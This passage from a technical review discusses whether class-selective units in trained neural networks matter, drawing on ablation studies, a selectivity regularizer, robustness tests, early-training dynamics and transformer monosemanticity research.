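| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19, first fully connected layer | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19, second fully connected layer | −0.10 | −0.13 |

All the correlations are negative, so removing more selective units did less harm. They come from late layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training might explain the different results. Most of the convolutional layers also had negative correlations.

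But removing a typical unit raised the loss by only 0.02 to 0.06 percent. The test images were also unusually easy, because Kanda and colleagues kept only the five that the networks classified best in each category. Hardly any of these units were unselective in the ordinary sense. Their example of a non-selective unit had an index of 0.71, which means it responded about six times as strongly to its preferred category as to the others on average. The median unit, with an index of about 0.90, responded about 19 times as strongly.

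Kanda and colleagues examined 597 AlexNet units that were more selective than the median and whose removal lowered the total loss. Removing one of these units typically raised the loss for its preferred category and lowered it for the others. The improvement in the other categories was almost guaranteed, because the units were chosen for lowering the total loss and those categories make up 999 of the 1,000. This selection does not explain the harm to the preferred category, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found.

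In a further experiment, Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once and varied the mix of more and less selective units in the layer. Networks with both kinds performed better than networks with only one. Selective units can therefore be useful as a group although each one is dispensable, or even slightly harmful, by itself.

### Redundancy and the order of removal

A unit may have a low importance score only because other units carry the same information. Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their small MNIST network and found that removing two together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. They took this as evidence of redundancy, but narrow margins could produce the same result. If the correct class wins by a margin of 3 and two unrelated units contribute 2 each to that margin, the network still classifies the image correctly after losing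 either unit, but not after losing both.

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet while dropping half the feature maps in its last convolutional layer at each step. Removing one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, perhaps because the network had learned redundancy there, but removing one from the layer below did more. The network was also 2 percent less accurate and had fewer units that matched a recognizable concept.

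Amjad and colleagues tried to solve this problem with ordered cumulative ablation. They ranked the units by mutual information or KL selectivity, removed them from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. If a measure reflects how important units are, removing the lowest-ranked units first should do less damage than random removal, and starting with the highest-ranked should do more. They used fully connected networks and averaged the results for each setting over 50 networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 35 on CIFAR-10.

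Ranking all the units of an MNIST network together gave a result similar to the one from 2018. Removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random, slightly more with weight decay and far more with dropout. But most of these units were in the first hidden layer and detected general features, so removing them took away input that the second layer depended on.

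Within a single layer, the result was usually the opposite. In networks with ReLU units, removing the units with low mutual information or KL selectivity generally did less damage than removing random units, and removing those with high values did more. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, where removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than removing random units.

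Amjad and colleagues call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses across the combined groups. Suppose three units in the first layer have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits of mutual information, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points. Three units in the second layer have 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. Within each layer, removing a more informative unit always does more damage, so the rank correlation between information and damage is 1, but across all six units it is −0.54.

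Pooling units across layers may well have contributed to the correlation of −0.428 on CIFAR-10, since selectivity rose with depth in those networks while the damage from removal fell. It cannot fully explain the result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer and found it negative in early layers and absent in later ones. The remaining disagreement could come from differences between the networks. Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional and used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship within layers when they used batch normalization or replaced ReLU with a smooth S-shaped function.

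Inactive units also make the relationship within layers look more meaningful than it is. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. Because inactive units have no information and no importance, they are enough to produce a positive correlation even if selectivity makes no difference among the active units.

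The fourth hidden layer shows why a ranking can fail when units share information. The network kept its full accuracy with only 100 of the highest-ranked units, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 to destroy its ability to classify. Many of those 250 units were informative but unnecessary as long as enough of the others remained, which no score calculated from one unit at a time can detect.

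### Selectivity for features

The 2018 correlations concern selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges. Ukita, also in 2018, tested units that prefer edges at a particular angle. According to Leavitt and Morcos, he found that orientation selectivity was associated with better generalization in convolutional networks, and that removing highly orientation-selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that this was true of shallow layers, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect.

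This suggests a reason for the negative correlation in the early layers of the 2018 networks. Edge detectors have a low class selectivity index, so if the network needs them, units with low class selectivity will tend to be more important in those layers. Measuring both kinds of selectivity for the same units would test this. If this is right, the negative correlation arises because the index measures the wrong kind of tuning for early layers, and it does not show that tuning is harmful.

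### The sentiment unit and other units in language models

The same question applies to language models, whose units can be selective for properties such as part of speech or sentiment. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) trained a linear classifier to read linguistic properties from the units of language and translation models, then ranked the units by the weight the classifier gave them. According to Amjad and colleagues, some properties were concentrated in a few units, while others were spread across many. Removing the highest-ranked units harmed the tagging of words by part of speech and meaning more than removing the same number of low-ranked units.

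Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) instead removed the single sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues had made famous. Leavitt and Morcos call the effect on performance equivocal and say the two findings seem hard to reconcile.

Redundancy may reconcile the two results. If other units in the model also carry sentiment, removing a single unit will change little, however accurately that unit tracks sentiment. Dalvi and colleagues removed a share of the units, which could include several that carry the same information. They also tested the models on tasks close to the one used to rank the units, so the high-ranked units should matter more there. Neither experiment settles whether selective units are generally more important in language models.

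### Class-specific units in an audio model

More recent work has taken the per-class test to sound. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, studied a model that had learned from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of them. It has 12 layers of 3,072 units. To find class-specific units, they recorded the share of clips in each class that gave a unit a positive activation, scaled these shares to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

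$$-\sum_{c} \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c$$

The entropy is low if a unit is active for few classes. In a dataset of ten genres, a unit that is active for half the classical clips, half the jazz clips and no others scores 0.69, while one active equally often for all ten genres scores 2.30. Unlike the selectivity index, this measure ignores how strong the activations are. Kawamura and colleagues then took the units with the lowest entropy and picked those most often active for a given class.

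They found 26 units shared by classical music and jazz, and 22 shared by angry and happy speech. They set each group to zero and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random units. In the speech data, zeroing the shared units lowered accuracy for anger and happiness and changed it only slightly for other emotions, while zeroing random units had smaller and more scattered effects. In the music data, zeroing the shared units reportedly improved accuracy for country and pop, and zeroing random units had no effect.

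The speech result matches the damage that Zhou and colleagues found in image networks. The music result is more like the gains for unrelated categories that Kanda and colleagues observed, but it is fragile because the dataset has only 100 clips per genre, and a few clips can change a genre's accuracy by several points. The comparison with random units is also weak because the chosen units were all often active for the classes being tested, while many random units may rarely respond to them. Comparing the chosen units with equally active but unselective ones would separate the effect of selectivity from that of activity.

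### Large weights and recovery through retraining

If class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, weight size might be a better one. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a filter's absolute weights predicted the damage from removing it, both overall and for the worst-hit class. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, questioned using weight size to judge importance. However, their "neurons" are single weights, so their results do not directly contradict findings about whole filters.

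They ranked every weight in three convolutional networks by absolute value and again by how much accuracy changed when they set that weight alone to zero. Only about 25 percent of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10 percent, so large weights are more likely than others to be important. Chen and colleagues warn that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which would push the overlap towards 10 percent even if weight size were an excellent guide to importance.

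Adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights at once in an 18-layer residual network lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether networks could adapt to losing some of their weights. They set one tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there, and trained the rest for 20 more passes through the data. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. After that loss, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent below the baseline according to the paper's summary, but near chance for the two residual networks on CIFAR-10 according to its results. When the researchers divided the top tenth into smaller bands, these two networks recovered almost fully from the loss of any band except a narrow one around the top 0.1 percent.

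The ranking covered the whole network at once, so it may have the same problem that Amjad and colleagues identified with selectivity. Typical weight size can differ between layers, so the largest weights may come mostly from a few layers. Removing them could block the signal at one point in the network, and retraining the rest would not make up for that. Ranking the weights within each layer would show whether their size or their location matters. Chen and colleagues mention lost capacity as a possible cause, and they report no variation between runs.

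Meyes and colleagues had earlier found that whole filters are often replaceable. They removed filters from a version of VGG-19 trained on ImageNet and then retrained it. Most of the lost accuracy returned within one round of retraining, even after they had removed up to 80 percent of the filters in one layer. A network can therefore rely heavily on a unit and still recover from losing it if it is retrained. The removed units were not chosen by class selectivity in either experiment, so it remains open whether networks recover more easily from losing selective units.

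### What ablation of a trained network cannot show

Leavitt and Morcos argue that reliance on single-unit ablation might explain much of the conflict between these studies. Training adjusts every weight with all the units present. Removing a unit afterwards shows how the trained network performs without it, when training did not prepare the network for its absence. It cannot show whether selective units benefit the network, or whether the network had to learn them to perform well.

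If removing a bed detector ruins a network's accuracy on bedrooms, that network uses its detector, but a good network may not need one. Another network might recognize bedrooms equally well from a combination of units, none of which responds especially to beds. If removing the detector does no harm, other units may carry the same information. Those units may all be selective for beds, so selectivity could be essential even though the network can lose any one of them without harm.

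Ablation also removes the whole unit, not just its selectivity. Selective units tend to be in deeper layers and active for fewer images, and either difference could affect how much damage their removal causes. Even a perfect correlation between selectivity and damage would not show which of these properties was responsible. Separating their effects requires an experiment that changes the units' selectivity during training without removing any units.

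## Whether networks need to learn class-selective units

Leavitt and Morcos changed class selectivity during training by including it in the loss. They could remove most of the selectivity from their networks with little or no drop in accuracy, and one kind of network became more accurate. Later experiments complicate this result, because selectivity affects how well a network classifies altered images and may help at the very start of training.

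### A penalty on selectivity

The class selectivity index compares a unit's average activations for different classes. These averages depend smoothly on the weights almost everywhere, so gradient descent can work out how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the index. Leavitt and Morcos added the index to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}$$

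The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. Here *y_c* is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ_c* is the network's probability for class *c*. In the second term, *SI* is the selectivity index of unit *u* in layer *l*, *U_l* is the number of units in that layer, and *L* is the number of convolutional layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

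With α at −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the mean to 0.22 reduces this term by 0.13, so the total loss still falls if the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

Averaging within each layer first keeps wide layers from dominating the overall mean. If one layer has 64 units with a mean index of 0.2 and another has 512 units with a mean of 0.6, this method gives 0.4, while pooling all 576 units would give 0.56. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer because its units have to be class-selective.

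Unlike ablation, the regularizer lets every weight adjust from the first training step and leaves the network intact for testing. If good classification required selective units, accuracy should fall as the regularizer lowers selectivity. Duplicate units don't confound this test, because the penalty acts on all the copies at once.

### Accuracy with less selective units

Leavitt and Morcos trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They trained a 20-layer residual network (ResNet20) and a 16-layer convolutional network (VGG16) on CIFAR-10. At each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

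| Network | Mean selectivity without the regularizer | Mean selectivity with it | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.0 points higher |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About 1 point lower |

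These changes in the index are large. A unit with an index of 0.35 responds to its preferred class about 2.1 times as strongly as its average response to the other classes. The ratio is about 1.6 at an index of 0.22, 1.3 at 0.12, and 1.02 at 0.01.

ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent at α = −1. Accuracy was significantly above the baseline at every value tested from −0.1 to −2.5, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular value of α. Once mean selectivity fell below about 0.10, accuracy dropped increasingly far below the baseline.

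ResNet20's first significant loss of accuracy came at α = −1, where mean selectivity was 0.07. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that this network learns more than three times the selectivity it needs for its best accuracy. The 2.5-fold reduction is a safer figure, because the loss was already detectable at a threefold reduction. VGG16 lost a little accuracy even at α = −0.1.

Only the ResNet18 results support the stronger claim that the selectivity networks learn on their own can reduce their accuracy. That network misclassified almost half its test images, so it had more room to improve than the CIFAR-10 networks. The penalty may also have improved accuracy for reasons unrelated to class selectivity, as many penalties on a network's weights or activations do.

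A low average could also hide a few very selective units. A mean of 0.12 could come from 12 percent of the units having an index of 1 and the rest having 0. This is much less of a concern for ResNet20, where the mean was about 0.01. If its layers were alike, only about one unit in a hundred could be fully selective, and the network still lost only about 2 points.

The effect also depended on the layer. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy and made little or no difference to ResNet20's. Penalizing it in only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, over a narrow range of α, and lowered ResNet20's. Leavitt and Morcos infer that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

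### Accuracy with more selective units

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested. ResNet18 fell to about 25 percent accuracy by α = 5. At a strength of 2, the networks with suppressed selectivity were 6 percent more accurate than those with promoted selectivity. ResNet20's accuracy fell faster and was down 5 percent by α = 0.7.

The reward may have lowered accuracy by killing units. ResNet20 developed more dead units as α rose, which would leave it with less capacity, although ResNet18 did not. To test this explanation, Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. A leaky unit always has a gradient, so it can recover. No dead units remained, but accuracy still collapsed as α rose.

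A unit could also reach a high index by being inactive for almost every image and responding weakly to a few images of one class. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by counting the images that gave each unit an activation above zero. At α = 0.7, most units in ResNet20 still responded to more than 80 percent of images. In ResNet18, more than a tenth of units were inactive for at least half the images only when α was 10 or higher, and accuracy had already dropped at much lower values of α.

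This rules out silent units but not nearly silent ones. A feature map's average is above zero if even one position is, so a large map can count as active for an image even if it hardly responds to it.

Very high selectivity should also hurt because the early layers of ResNet18 have only 64 feature maps, while Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If each map responded to only one class, at least 136 classes would produce no response in that layer, so the layer could not distinguish them from each other. Units in early layers also respond only to small patches of the image, which rarely identify a class. But the harm began at such low values of α that this limit can't be the whole explanation.

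### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

The regularizer penalizes selectivity only in individual units. A network could lower the penalty by detecting classes with combinations of units instead, which the next layer could still use.

Suppose a layer has four units, each with an activation of 1 for a different one of four classes and 0 for the others. Every unit has a selectivity index of 1. Now replace them with three units that are active for classes A and B, A and C, and A and D, and a fourth that is active for all four classes. Their indexes are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the mean falls to 0.375. Adding the first three activations, subtracting the fourth and halving the result still gives 1 for class A and 0 for every other class, and similar sums recover the other three original units. The layer therefore holds the same information in a form that is just as easy to use, although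 its individual units are less selective.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. One was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by looking for the weighted sum of units in each that correlate best across the same images:

$$d = 1 - \max_{w,\,s}\; \text{corr}\big(w^\top L_1,\; s^\top L_2\big)$$

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ hold the two layers' activations, and *w* and *s* are the weights of the two sums. The version they used combines several such pairs into one distance. The distance is zero for the two layers in the example because each unit in one is an exact weighted sum of units in the other.

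Networks trained from different starting weights are never this similar, so the comparison needs a baseline. For each α, Leavitt and Morcos measured the distances between all 190 pairs of the 20 regularized networks, and between all 400 pairs of one regularized and one unregularized network. If the regularizer had only mixed the units, the two sets of distances should have been about the same. But the regularized networks were farther from the unregularized ones than from each other at every α in ResNet20 and at every α except −0.1 in ResNet18, and the difference grew as the penalty got stronger.

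The regularizer therefore seems to have done more than mix the units, but the distance doesn't show what else changed. The class detectors could have moved into combinations of units while the network also changed in some unrelated way. The baseline could also be too low if regularized networks are more alike than unregularized ones. Measuring the distances among the unregularized networks would settle that.

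For the other check, Leavitt and Morcos measured hidden selectivity directly. In each layer, they used an optimizer to search for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity index on validation images, then calculated the index along those directions on test images. They treat the result as an upper bound on the class selectivity that linear combinations of units could recover, although the search considered only perpendicular sets and might have missed more selective ones.

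The network-wide average of this bound fell as the penalty grew, so the regularizer reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units. However, the bound hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers are too close to the output for the regularizer to have much effect.

The output layer of a residual network calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. If the network classifies well, the weighted sum for "frog" has to be higher for frogs than for most other images, so the last hidden layer must contain a direction that favours frogs. The objection is therefore largely correct for this layer, where the regularizer removed class-selective units but class-selective directions remained. Earlier layers lost some of both.

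A network could also lower the index by raising every unit's baseline activation, which the next layer could cancel by subtracting a constant. Three results count against this explanation. Canonical correlation ignores added constants, and the search for selective directions set the lowest activation along each direction to zero before calculating the index. Leavitt and Morcos also measured selectivity by "precision", the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Precision fell consistently as the penalty grew, although adding a constant doesn't change which images activate a unit most.

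### Corrupted and adversarial images

These accuracies came from clean test images. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested how selectivity affects performance on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, at several levels of severity.

Suppressing selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on the corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, averaged over all kinds and severities of corruption, from 13.5 percent without the regularizer to 17 percent at α = −2. Accuracy improved for all 15 kinds of corruption. A 50-layer network improved for 14 of the 15, and ResNet20 for 14 of the 19 kinds in the CIFAR-10 set. Promoting selectivity made no difference at first and then lowered accuracy.

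Part of the gain could reflect higher accuracy on clean images. In an earlier version of the work, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) corrected for this by dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. The pattern was similar, although ResNet18 then improved for only 12 of the 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity.

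Adversarial images gave the opposite result. An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image's pixels, chosen to reduce the particular network's performance as much as possible. Leavitt and Morcos used one attack that takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss, and another that takes many small steps. Once the changes were large enough to outweigh differences in accuracy on unaltered images, the more selective networks generally withstood both attacks better. The exceptions were the two most selective versions of ResNet20, which were already inaccurate on unaltered images.

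Averaging may explain why less selective networks cope better with natural corruption. If a signal depends on one unit, and a corrupted image shifts that unit's activation by a random amount with standard deviation 1, the error in the signal also has standard deviation 1. If 100 units each carry a hundredth of the signal and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the combined error is only 0.1. But an attacker can shift all 100 units by 1 in the same harmful direction, which produces an error of 1.

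On this argument, low selectivity should neither protect against attacks nor make them worse. But Leavitt and Morcos found that it made the networks more sensitive, so a small change in the pixels could change the output more. Units in the less selective networks also responded to such changes more consistently from image to image, and the changes spread over more directions in the early layers, especially under attack. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that low selectivity makes networks easier to attack.

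Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, lowered selectivity about as much as an α between −0.1 and −0.2. Training on adversarial images raised selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it more. They take this as evidence that robustness and selectivity affect each other. But a training method can change each of them separately. They had identified the same weakness in the experiments with batch normalization.

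*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that monosemantic features, which respond to only one concept, are more robust to input noise, wrong labels and real images unlike those in training. This need not conflict with the result for natural corruption, though it seems to, because a feature such as a wheel detector can be monosemantic without being selective for one class.

Robustness to altered images also differs from robustness to the loss of units. Batch normalization made networks less selective and more tolerant of ablation, but this did not show whether one change caused the other. Cumulatively ablating units in networks trained with the selectivity regularizer would test this directly.

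### Selective units early in training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied the course of training to find out why networks learn class-selective units if they can do without them. They followed a 50-layer residual network, which has four successive groups of layers, through 90 passes over the ImageNet data.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first pass. The rise was visible after 2,000 of the roughly 10,000 training steps in that pass. Selectivity then fell within a few passes and levelled off in the first three groups, but stayed high in the last.

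Ranadive and colleagues removed feature maps at different stages of training, either in random order or starting with the most selective. They rescaled accuracy to compare the stages. In the first and third groups, removing the most selective maps first did more damage early in training than later. The trend in the second group was less clear. Random removal did about the same damage at every stage, so the networks were not simply more fragile early in training.

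But in these three groups, removing random maps always did more damage than removing the selective maps first, even at the start of training. The selective maps mattered more early in training than they did later. Removing them first did more damage than random removal only in the last group.

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the early rise in selectivity matters for learning by applying the regularizer, with α = −20, to the first three groups and varying when it was on.

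| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| From the start, without a break | Much lower, with no recovery within 60 passes |
| During the first four passes only | Recovered by about the 20th pass |
| From the end of the first pass, or later | Similar |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective units are essential in a critical period during the first pass. The middle row of the table supports a weaker conclusion. Those networks also missed the early rise in selectivity, but they caught up once the penalty stopped. Only a penalty that was strong at the start and then continued did lasting harm, which suggests that early selectivity makes learning easier but that a network can recover from missing it.

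The strength of the penalty may also matter. With a mean index of 0.35, an α of −20 adds 7 to the loss, while guessing among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The penalty could therefore count as much as the classification loss before the network has learned anything useful. Consistent with this, an α of −1 from the start made little difference, −5 did some harm, and −10 and −20 did much more. The large penalties might have done this harm by disrupting early training, rather than specifically by reducing selectivity. Penalizing another property of the units by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

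The number of classes adds another difficulty. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index on each mini-batch, which held about 20 images per class for Tiny ImageNet and 26 for CIFAR-10. Ranadive and colleagues trained with batches of 256 images drawn from 1,000 classes, so each batch contained about 226 classes on average, most with a single image. If they also calculated the index on each batch, the penalty acted on selectivity for individual images about as much as on selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos describe datasets with many classes as an open problem for the regularizer.

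Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selectivity might appear early because a network with random starting weights may behave almost like a linear function, so that all its layers learn the same crude distinctions between classes at once. Later layers could then use the class information in earlier ones as a shortcut. The layers' activations were much more alike in the first few passes than afterwards, but this is only indirect evidence of linearity, and they leave the mechanism an open question. Adding selectivity during this period didn't help, and rewarding it in the first pass alone lowered accuracy.

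### What "not necessary" means

A network may need class-selective units to learn, even if it does not need them once trained. Leavitt and Morcos showed that the networks they tested did not need them after training, since ResNet20 classified nearly as well as usual with units that barely distinguished one class from another.

They also bear on the second point, because the penalty applied throughout training. ResNet18 improved with a mild penalty from the start. This fits the ImageNet results, where only a strong penalty did harm and a mild one may have let some selectivity develop in the first pass. Both sets of experiments are therefore compatible with a temporary role for class-selective units. A network could use them to reach a rough classification quickly, then replace most of them with features that several classes share. Ranadive and colleagues propose that the selective units remaining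 in the early and middle layers are left over from that stage, which would explain why removing them later does so little damage.

These findings don't extend to the last layers, where selectivity stayed high throughout training, removing selective maps did more damage than removing random ones, and the regularizer left class-selective directions in place. Class-selective units can therefore fairly be called unnecessary in the early and middle layers of a trained image classifier. Near the output, a network needs class selectivity, though it can spread it over several units.

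### Transformers and other kinds of selectivity

All these experiments used convolutional networks that classify images, and Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results may not carry over to other tasks. The obvious next test would be on transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models, but as of October 2026 no study appears to have trained one with the class selectivity regularizer.

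The method would need changes for many transformers, because they use an activation function called GELU, which can give slightly negative values, and the index assumes that activations are never negative. For a unit that averages 1 for one class and −0.1 for the other nine, the usual formula gives 1.1/0.9, or 1.22, which is above the index's maximum of 1. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this by using absolute values in the denominator and comparing the highest class average with the average over all classes, which gives 0.98 for the same unit. It used this version to measure selectivity in an image transformer, not to control it. Language models raise a further problem, because predicting the next word involves no small set of classes for which a unit could be selective.

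Ablation studies of transformers still find units that strongly affect performance. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), switching off a chosen 0.12 percent of a language model's units lowered its performance from 60.6 to 37.1 percent, while switching off the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Like other ablations, this does not show whether another model could have learned not to rely on such units.

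The closest experiment that intervenes in training is by Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*. They tried to reduce monosemantic units in several networks, including transformers. Because labelling concepts is slow, they used a score that needs no labels. It measures how far a unit's current activation *z* is from its usual mean, relative to its variance *S*²:

$$\phi = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

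A unit with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 9 when its activation reaches 7. The score is based on the idea that a unit tuned to one rare concept is usually quiet and occasionally very active.

When a unit scored highly, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with its mean, so that later layers no longer received its signal. Replacement alone can make the unit's activation even more extreme. For example, if the network requires a value of 7 but receives 1, training pushes the activation up. They therefore reversed the sign of the gradient passing back through the unit, which pushes the activation towards its mean instead.

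They applied the method while adapting pretrained models to new tasks. The average score of BERT, an early language model, rose from 79.6 to 80.2 on a set of language tests, and to 80.5 after they tuned the method's settings. One test contributed over 40 percent of that gain. Three sizes of Swin, an image transformer, improved by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet.

These gains agree with ResNet18's, but their link to selectivity is weak. The score doesn't involve classes, so a unit that reacts strongly to a few unrelated images also scores highly. A single update with the method lowered the score by only 0.013 percent on average, compared with 0.003 percent in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small drop to a small learning rate, but this per-update figure doesn't show how much less monosemantic the finished models were. Replacing activations also resembles dropout, which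 can improve accuracy for other reasons. Replacing them without reversing the gradient helped less on the language tests, so the reversal probably contributed to the gains.

Wang and colleagues started from the idea that larger language models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic units. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, where they found no consistent relationship, on one measure, between monosemanticity and size in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models. They argue for encouraging monosemanticity instead. When they fine-tuned Llama models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, penalizing similar activations for different inputs improved the results.

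The penalty used by Yan and colleagues has the problem that Leavitt and Morcos had to rule out. Yan and colleagues treat dissimilar activations as a sign of monosemantic units, but rotating a layer's activation space doesn't change how similar the activations for any two inputs are. A layer in which each unit detects one concept would get the same score as a rotated version in which no unit does. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether single units should be selective.

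*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) measured class selectivity in single units but didn't try to control it. The study trained image transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with a penalty that encourages smoothly varying weights, and single units became no more monosemantic. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared the selectivity of units in trained models, so it can't establish what those models needed to learn.

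Even within image models, the regularizer tests only class selectivity, and penalizing it may not affect units tuned to simpler features such as edges. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) studied orientation selectivity in image transformers. Many units were selective for orientation early in training. Over time, the early and middle layers gained more of these units, while deeper layers lost them. In the residual networks of Ranadive and colleagues, by contrast, class selectivity faded from the early and middle layers and stayed high in the final layers. The architectures differ, but the contrast suggests that a network's early layers could lose class selectivity while becoming more selective for simple features. Training networks with a penalty on orientation selectivity would test whether they need it.
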